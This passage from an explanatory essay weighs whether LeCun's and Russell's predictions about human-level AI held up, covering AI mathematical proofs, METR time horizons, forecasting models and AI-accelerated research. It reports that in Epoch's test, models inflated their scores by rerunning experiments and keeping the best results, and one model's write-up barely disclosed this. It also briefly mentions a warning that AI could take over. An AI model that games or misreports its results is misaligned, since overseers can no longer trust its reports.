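operations, where c is a positive constant. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A shortcut of the kind Valiant ruled out would take at most n^k operations for some fixed k, which is the same as e^(k log n). Because (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no such shortcut exists. It does so slowly. If c were 1, the bound would pass n² at about n = 3,000 but would not pass n³ until n was over 500 billion. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, so a large gap remains for someone to close.

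Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Chinese, "Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day") that an internal version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. Zhang also cites Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher, who thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Aaronson points out that neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme aimed at a closely related question. The models used a more direct approach.

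Aaronson describes another result from the same day that did not depend on Lean. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. Computer scientists had looked for a method this fast for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had generated all the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked the argument themselves and simplified it.

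These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's 2024 remark, which he has since softened, that AI systems "can't invent new things". VentureBeat notes that people still choose most of the problems and often suggest a first approach, but professors do the same with very good students.

Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity, which took about 400 million tokens. Physicists are still arguing about the theory. Lean could check the algebra in such a theory, but not whether nature follows the equations.

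### How long a task agents can finish

LeCun accepted in 2024 that language models could help people write code, but agents now do much more than help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures agents' progress by giving them software tasks and recording how long skilled people need for the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The agent may take much less or much more time than a person would.

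| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | About a work week |

This measure had barely changed in the year before LeCun's lecture in March 2024. It then grew from four minutes to roughly 40 hours, a factor of 600, in under three years.

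The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on METR's November update. An earlier online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, found a similar pace, about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. It linked the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing budgets. The November figures show no slowdown yet.

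In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged that forecast much too conservative.

The individual figures are less certain than the trend. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's (2026) collection were eight hours or longer. Another is that nobody has timed people on many of the longest tasks, so METR has to estimate those times.

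ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid early growth after LeCun's lecture required little improvement in the systems, but the growth from five hours to a work week required substantial improvement.

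### Work that is hard to check

METR's software tasks suit AI systems in one respect, because a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. For the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tried tasks that call for judgment, as described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the designs good enough, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

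AI systems are also improving at this kind of work. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

AI systems have had similar results on ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

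OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company's systems could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", about the tasks its researchers delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives that post's main results. Working without help, agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex programming for the software that runs finished models.

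A 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 percent horizon of at most about four hours on this work, a tenth of the work week that METR measured.

The gap is wider for anyone who needs reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on 16-minute tasks inside OpenAI and on 9-minute tasks inside Google. For the same models and success rate, estimates based on METR's chart give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would make the agents look worse than they are. A great many tasks would have to be impossible to explain a 33-fold difference.

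LeCun's prediction about planning was wrong for long tasks with a clear goal and a way to test the result. AI agents remain much less dependable at real jobs, which often have neither.

### Did language models reach a plateau?

Russell made his own prediction in December 2025, when he told Whitworth that language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the good text. The longest time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours. Less than a year later it was about eight times as long, and language models had proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. Russell had hedged his statement, but the models clearly had not reached a plateau.

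Other measures give similar results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and set a record in mathematics. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined confidential company data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, partly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

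Russell may still have been right that good text would run short, but reinforcement learning does not need new human writing. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America attributes much of the progress in mathematics and programming to this method. So even with a shortage of good text, developers could still improve their models quickly on tasks that a program can mark.

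If that explanation is correct, progress should be slower on tasks that are hard to mark, and Naam's figures suggest that it is. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably do for its staff grew, but much more slowly than METR's trend would imply.

### Robots, cars and learning from few examples

LeCun's comparisons with children and teenagers have held up best. Even with hierarchical planning, a robot arm given only a picture of the goal moved a cup into place in 70 percent of trials. At that rate, a robot would put away ten cups without a failure in only about 3 percent of attempts.

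LeCun's formula for compounding error applies with more force to robots than to language models. An agent can delete a wrong line of a proof, and a robot that misses a cup can try again, but a robot that drops a glass cannot undo the mistake. Trial and error is also a slow way to train a robot, because failed attempts take longer in a kitchen than in a computer.

Whether AI can drive a car depends on the standard used. Engineers call a car level 5 if it can drive itself anywhere a person could, and level 4 if it can do so only in certain places or conditions. Waymo's level 4 cars carry passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. LeCun is right that level 5 does not exist, but AI could already drive a taxi through San Francisco in 2024.

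LeCun's deeper complaint is that machines need far more experience than people do. Meta's V-JEPA 2 allows a rough comparison because, like a teenager learning to drive, it had a long period of watching and then a short period of practice. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours and learns to drive in about 20. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, about 11 times as much, and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, about 3 times as much. The practice time is surprisingly close to a person's, but the model learned only to move cups and boxes a short distance with some human help.

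LeCun now defines intelligence as learning. In 2026 he argued that language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He used a line attributed to the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

By one reading of that line, the November proofs pass easily, since nobody had known how to prove VP ≠ VNP. LeCun presumably means it more strictly, so that the kind of problem must also be new. Claude had trained on a great deal of mathematics before it proved anything original, but a test that excludes prior training in the subject would also exclude every human mathematician. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, takes a position between the two. He told the same outlet that he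 would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still can't learn from experience.

### Symbols and noisy data

LeCun extends his contrast between text and video to explain why AI can prove theorems but not clear a table. He argues that code and mathematics, like text, consist of discrete symbols, while cameras and other sensors produce continuous, noisy data. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese account of his Seoul speech, reports his view that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, whereas most information in the real world is much harder to predict.

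"Predictable" poorly describes a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Each symbol in it may be easy to guess from the ones before, but the overall route was not. The explanation also fails to account for METR's results. Models are still worse than people at designing a test and judging a philosophical argument, although both tasks involve only words.

AI performance seems to depend at least as much on whether a program can check the answer as on whether the data consist of symbols. Proofs and software have both advantages. A philosophical argument is made of symbols, but no program can reliably judge it. When a robot moves a cup, a camera can often confirm that the cup has arrived, but the robot has to deal with noisy images, friction and slow practice. Models are weaker at both philosophy and moving objects than at mathematics, and LeCun's distinction between symbols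 and other data explains only their weakness at moving objects.

This affects the argument over whether AGI has already arrived, which LeCun took up in July 2026 with Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University. Someone who judges AI by its proofs can make a strong case that AGI has arrived. AI's performance on household work suggests that it has not, as does its performance on the office work Epoch tested, which requires no robot.

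### Is this the redesign LeCun asked for?

LeCun wrote in 2024 that the flaws of language models were "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He could argue that developers have since made such a redesign. A model that writes a proof step, checks it with Lean and tries again if the step fails is doing something like the planning loop in his 2022 paper. Lean also does part of what he wants a world model to do, because it determines exactly what follows from each step.

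The main component of current AI systems is still a language model that produces one token at a time. Developers kept the generative models that LeCun had told researchers to abandon, and used far more reinforcement learning, which he wanted to keep to a minimum. If these systems count as the redesign he called for, almost any improvement would have counted, and his prediction could never have failed.

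LeCun was wrong about mathematics, reasoning and tools, but his claim that language models cannot reach human level remains open. The additions to language models work best when people can provide an exact checker, as they did for mathematical proofs with Lean. A household robot has no exact checker, so it must learn from experience what counts as a good result. What it learns can be badly wrong, as the Go program KataGo's evaluations of rings of stones were. LeCun's own research addresses this part of the problem.

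His mistake also suggests that a design can be hard to recognise, even for someone who knows the field as well as anyone. Language models, reinforcement learning, written reasoning, tools and Lean all existed when he gave his lecture in March 2024, but he did not see in them a design for a machine that could do research mathematics. Less than three years later, developers had built one, mostly by combining and enlarging those parts.

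## Estimating arrival when an idea is missing

LeCun and Russell agree that human-level AI needs ideas that nobody has had yet. If so, nobody can build it today, but it could be three years away or fifty. Anyone who calls it distant has to estimate how many ideas are missing, how fast researchers will find them, and how long it will take to turn the last one into a working machine.

### Rutherford and Szilard

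Russell often uses a story from nuclear physics to answer the claim that a missing idea means a long wait. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in the next morning's *Times* and was irritated. He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while waiting to cross a street. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

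Szilard's idea relied on the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory the year before. Physicists usually broke up nuclei by firing protons and other positively charged particles at them. Nuclei are also positively charged and repel such particles, so the method used far more energy than it released. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off reactions in two more nuclei, then four, then eight. About 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

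"Essentially solved" is generous, because Szilard did not know of any element that behaved this way. The full sequence took much longer than a day:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 September 1933 | Rutherford dismisses atomic power |
| 12 September 1933 | Szilard reads the report and conceives the chain reaction |
| 1934 | Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombards uranium with neutrons and splits some of the atoms without realising it |
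| December 1938 | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in bombarded uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch work out that the nucleus has split |
| March 1939 | Szilard and Walter Zinn find that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons |
| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team starts the first reactor, in Chicago |
| July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb |

Atomic power was missing at least two ideas in September 1933. The first, the neutron chain reaction, came within a day. The second, nuclear fission, took five years, although Fermi had produced evidence of it in 1934. Szilard tested other elements without success and came close to giving up. In December 1938, the month Hahn and Strassmann made their discovery, he told the British Admiralty that it no longer needed to keep his patent on the chain reaction. He had become too pessimistic just as the second idea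 arrived, much as Rutherford had been the day before the first. Building a reactor took just under four years from the discovery of fission.

Rutherford was right that the method he knew best would never produce useful power, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would. LeCun similarly claims that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, though he expects other methods to succeed.

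### Fusion and hand-picked examples

Nuclear fusion gives the opposite impression. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that the sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, and in 1934 Rutherford and two colleagues fused nuclei of heavy hydrogen in Cambridge. Governments have paid for research on fusion power since the 1950s. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet, and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. More than 90 years after the Cambridge experiment, there is still no commercial fusion power station.

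Fusion is not quite a counterexample to Russell, because the long wait came after physicists understood the principle. It shows that a working machine can come long after the principle is known, so even a sudden breakthrough in AI might not bring human-level AI quickly. But the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so fusion became dangerous long before anyone could use it to run a power station.

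A more serious objection is that Russell picked his example because the answer came so fast. Usually, when an expert calls something impossible, nobody invents it the next day. Researchers have been looking for a superconductor that works at room temperature and normal pressure for generations. In AI, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. A fair estimate from history would require listing the problems that past experts considered unsolved, without choosing them by how they turned out, and then seeing how long each one took.

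A single example still refutes the claim that a missing idea *must* mean a long wait, but it doesn't show how likely a short wait is.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many versions of the argument that AI has no clear path to human level, and they put several under the heading "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". The heading is unkind, and they treat the sceptics as mistaken from the start, but it identifies a real gap in the argument, because someone who cannot see the path does not know whether it is long or short.

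### How the odds depend on what is missing

A simple model shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that human-level AI needs three more breakthroughs and that researchers make them at random times, one every five years on average. In ten years they will make two on average, but they may be lucky or unlucky. If m is the average number of breakthroughs in the period, the probability of at least three is

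1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

With m = 2, the probability is about 32 percent. If breakthroughs come twice as fast, m = 4 and it rises to about 76 percent.

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured the rate, and three is only a guess at what LeCun means by "a few" breakthroughs and Russell's summariser by "several". Other guesses give very different results:

| Breakthroughs still needed | Chance of making them all within ten years, at one every five years | Chance at one every two and a half years |
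|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

The first two rows match Hassabis's view in January 2026 that one or two breakthroughs might be enough. The last row matches Russell's old estimate of at least half a dozen. Someone who believes the last row has good reason to call human-level AI distant, because that row assumes many missing ideas and a slow rate of finding them. A missing idea does not by itself mean that human-level AI is distant.

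The model assumes that the breakthroughs come one after another, which gives a 32 percent chance of all three within ten years. If three separate teams each worked on one of the problems at the same time, and each needed five years on average, the chance would rise to about 65 percent. If the breakthroughs came one after another but engineers then needed four more years for building, as Fermi and his colleagues did after the discovery of fission, all three would have to arrive within six years, and the chance would fall to 12 percent.

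The rate of breakthroughs is hard to estimate from history because it is often unclear when each one happened. Russell, for example, traced advances in speech recognition and machine vision to much older ideas. The 2010s therefore had several breakthroughs if each is dated by its first impressive result, but few if each is dated by the idea behind it. The model also depends on researchers recognizing a breakthrough when they see one, which Fermi failed to do.

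### What experts expect

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts for *Deep limitations?* (2021), a study of why researchers disagree about deep learning. Together, the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open scientific questions about abstraction, generalising beyond the training data, models that explain causes, whether planning emerges from training, and whether a machine must intervene in the world to learn how it works. Optimists and pessimists often recognised the same weakness but disagreed about whether more training would remove it. With 25 interviews, the study can identify reasons for disagreement but not how common each view is.

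In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a larger survey, with answers from 475 AI researchers. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Russell was on the panel that organised the study.

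This result is good evidence that researchers widely shared the first premise of the case for waiting, that nobody has a design. It is not evidence for or against the second premise, because respondents were not asked for a date. Those who expected the missing idea within a year would have given the same answer as those who expected it decades later. The survey also came before most of the progress in reasoning models and agents, and the term "current approaches" is vague enough that respondents could have disagreed about whether it included them.

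The Forecasting Research Institute does ask for dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced its panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer new questions every few weeks or months. The institute also asks superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In June 2026 the median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts, assuming that it arrives this century.

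AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 only if that assumption is true, and the median expert gave it an 80 percent chance of being true. Together, the two answers suggest roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent), so the date by which AGI is as likely as not would be later. However, the first machine capable of human-level work could exist years before any system passes the strict test in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

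The experts also disagreed a lot, which the median doesn't show. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Many experts would therefore have put a fair amount of probability on dates decades before or after their own median.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, gave much earlier dates. They put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which uses figures from February 2026. Metaculus has its own four-condition definition of AGI, so some of the gap of 17 years or more comes from the difference in definitions. Some probably also comes from who takes part, since people who expect AGI soon have more reason to visit a page about it.

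### How recent forecasts have turned out

Forecasts about 2025 and 2026 can now be checked, unlike those for 2050. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared many of these forecasts, including his own, with 18 months of results. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
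|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that agents complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
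| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on the first two tests but still much too cautious. The experts did worse. Their median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 was 14 percent in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. They answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and the best model was at 53 percent by the end of that December.

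The largest miss was in mathematics. The researchers' question mentioned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so its proof in November came about 28 years before the median date. The experts on the institute's panel had thought such a result more likely, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a major mathematical result by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

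He offers two explanations for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. He also misjudged how scores rise. When a model is improving steadily, going from 2 to 4 percent on a hard test can take as long as going from 10 to 20 percent, so someone who expects another two points after the first jump will forecast much too low a score.

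Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that when those leaders promised something within six months, a forecast of 6 to 18 months would have done well. This counts against dismissing company forecasts as marketing.

Not every date should move forward by the same amount, though. Most of these forecasts concern tests that a program can mark, where AI has improved fastest. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. If AGI requires success in nearly every desk job, a forecast for it depends on both kinds of progress. The scores are a good reason to distrust a confident claim that human-level AI is decades away, but a weaker reason to expect it in 2027.

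### The revisions of late 2026

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates for human-level AI forward in the autumn of 2026. In January, Hassabis had put it five to ten years away. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026). He still defined it as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, so he had not lowered the standard. Hunt does not explain why Hassabis, who leads one of the companies trying to build such a system, changed his mind.

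*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace, and that he called for a pause. Christiano was describing a possible loss of human control, which is a different event from the arrival of human-level AI, and either could happen without the other.

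The AI Futures Project, a research group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months, so its changes of mind are easy to follow. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's speed, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of programming at an AI company had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's dates had moved only slightly earlier.

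The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, which is close to what most people would call human-level AI.

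The group used several methods to estimate these dates. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model gave a median of February 2027 when the group kept only the runs that matched recent evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, and on one outside assessment of it. Three months earlier, even in its most aggressive forecast, the group had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up it now thought had happened, and it could not say with confidence where its model had gone wrong.

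Mowshowitz, who had expected rapid progress all along, thought the group had overreacted. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. By contrast, Voss cites Tim Dettmers, who studies how efficiently computers run AI and who predicted in December 2025 that progress would stall by 2027. Dettmers pointed out that one generation of Nvidia chips tripled performance for 1.7 times the power, while the next delivered only 2.5 times the performance for another 1.7-fold increase in power and twice the chip area. His argument is weaker if better algorithms can make up for slower hardware gains.

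### Can AI supply the missing ideas?

METR's study of Anthropic, which changed many minds, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If AI also doubles the rate of breakthroughs, the simple model's chance of at least three within ten years rises from 32 to 76 percent. METR did not measure breakthroughs, however, so its estimate does not show that they are coming twice as fast.

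METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4.

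METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project took 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's guess is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", as METR puts it, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

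If the guess is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so to double overall progress it has to make algorithmic progress two to three times as fast.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress grows with the square root of each. If the computing power stays on its old path, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done.
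3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her rough estimate for the present is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them, and Cotra says her figure could be substantially too high or too low.

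Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption in the second step that computing power for experiments stayed on its old path. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

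Suppose algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If computing power has not changed, researchers must be getting about 5.3 times as much done. If computing power has grown in step with their output, both need to be only 2.5 times as large, because the exponents add up to 1. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for *training* did not explain its result, but experiments are a separate use of the same chips. Progress becomes faster in both accounts, but in Tadepalli's, more of the gain depends on the supply of chips, which is limited by money and electricity.

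Epoch AI tried to measure something closer to a missing idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of training language models. For comparison, Epoch chose self-distillation policy optimisation, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published it too recently for either AI to have seen it. Each AI had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and was responsible for the whole project, from the first idea to the final write-up.

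Neither Sol nor Fable invented anything comparable to the human technique. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of that technique's gain by a generous measure, but only 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not help.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance, and if they follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average beat its true score by about one and a half standard deviations. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up barely mentioned them. Lean rejects a faulty proof however many times a model submits it, but repeating a noisy experiment will eventually produce a good score by luck. This may be one reason AI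 has made famous discoveries in mathematics before making comparable ones in AI research.

Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the paper on the human technique. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding that technique without crediting it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. In a separate test, reported in Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), five AI models were given 25 machine-learning research problems and 12 hours, and all fell short of the target.

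Epoch's test covers a single invention, and most human researchers would also fail to match a particular good paper on demand. Anthropic's staff use stronger models than the public can access, they have far more computing power, and people choose which ideas to pursue. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

The two findings are compatible because a company can double its pace without AI producing any deep ideas. Much of AI research is writing code, running experiments, fixing failures and adjusting existing methods, and agents are good at most of that. METR's index also consists mainly of well-defined tasks, where existing methods were already working. Data efficiency and learning from experience, which Russell and LeCun consider unsolved, could remain so while the index rises quickly.

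Faster routine work could still lead to a missing idea sooner. If researchers already have the right idea but dismissed it after a weak first trial, faster experiments will help them find it, much as a more thorough chemist in Rome might have found fission in 1934. Language models might also produce the idea. The November proofs included new mathematical ideas, so originality does not seem to be beyond these models, but in machine learning they have lacked a quick and reliable way to tell a good idea from a lucky run.

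Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee ever-faster progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation is much closer than he had believed, but he changed his view of what would follow only moderately. Automated researchers would still have to wait for experiments, and it may take very large training runs to show the value of some algorithms. He considers it significant that progress has already doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the most pessimistic economic models, though a shortage could still appear later.

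The simple model can include such a delay. If AI doesn't change the rate of breakthroughs for the next five years and then doubles it, the chance of at least three breakthroughs within ten years is about 58 percent.

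## Whether safety work should wait for a design

Nobody can reliably say when the missing ideas will arrive, so LeCun would have safety researchers wait until a credible design appears. Russell wants them to start now, and wanted this even when he thought the danger was decades away. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked specialists when they expected superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level. Russell chose "more than 25 years", and Etzioni took such answers as evidence that few experts saw a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that by this logic people should also ignore climate change.

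### LeCun's case for waiting

LeCun argues that engineers make machines safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and improving them. In a *Financial Times* interview summarised by CoinGeek, he said the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until researchers had a design that could learn as well as a cat, and he compared regulating AI to regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s. He made a similar comparison to working on turbojet safety in 1920 in the Twitter exchange where he asked for "a semi credible design". He accepts that people will make mistakes, and lists some past ones in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Early jetliners lost wings, early cars had no seat belts and roads had no speed limits. Engineers and governments fixed these problems after people had died, and humanity survived.

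Work on an imagined machine can also be wasted. Someone who wanted to prevent plane crashes in 1850 might have studied how to stop flapping wings from tearing. AI safety researchers have worried about this too. *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (Kumar, 2016) describes a project at Oxford whose leader did not expect superintelligent systems to use the architectures of the day. The next year, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Safeguards fitted to the details of 2016's leading systems would have needed at least some rework.

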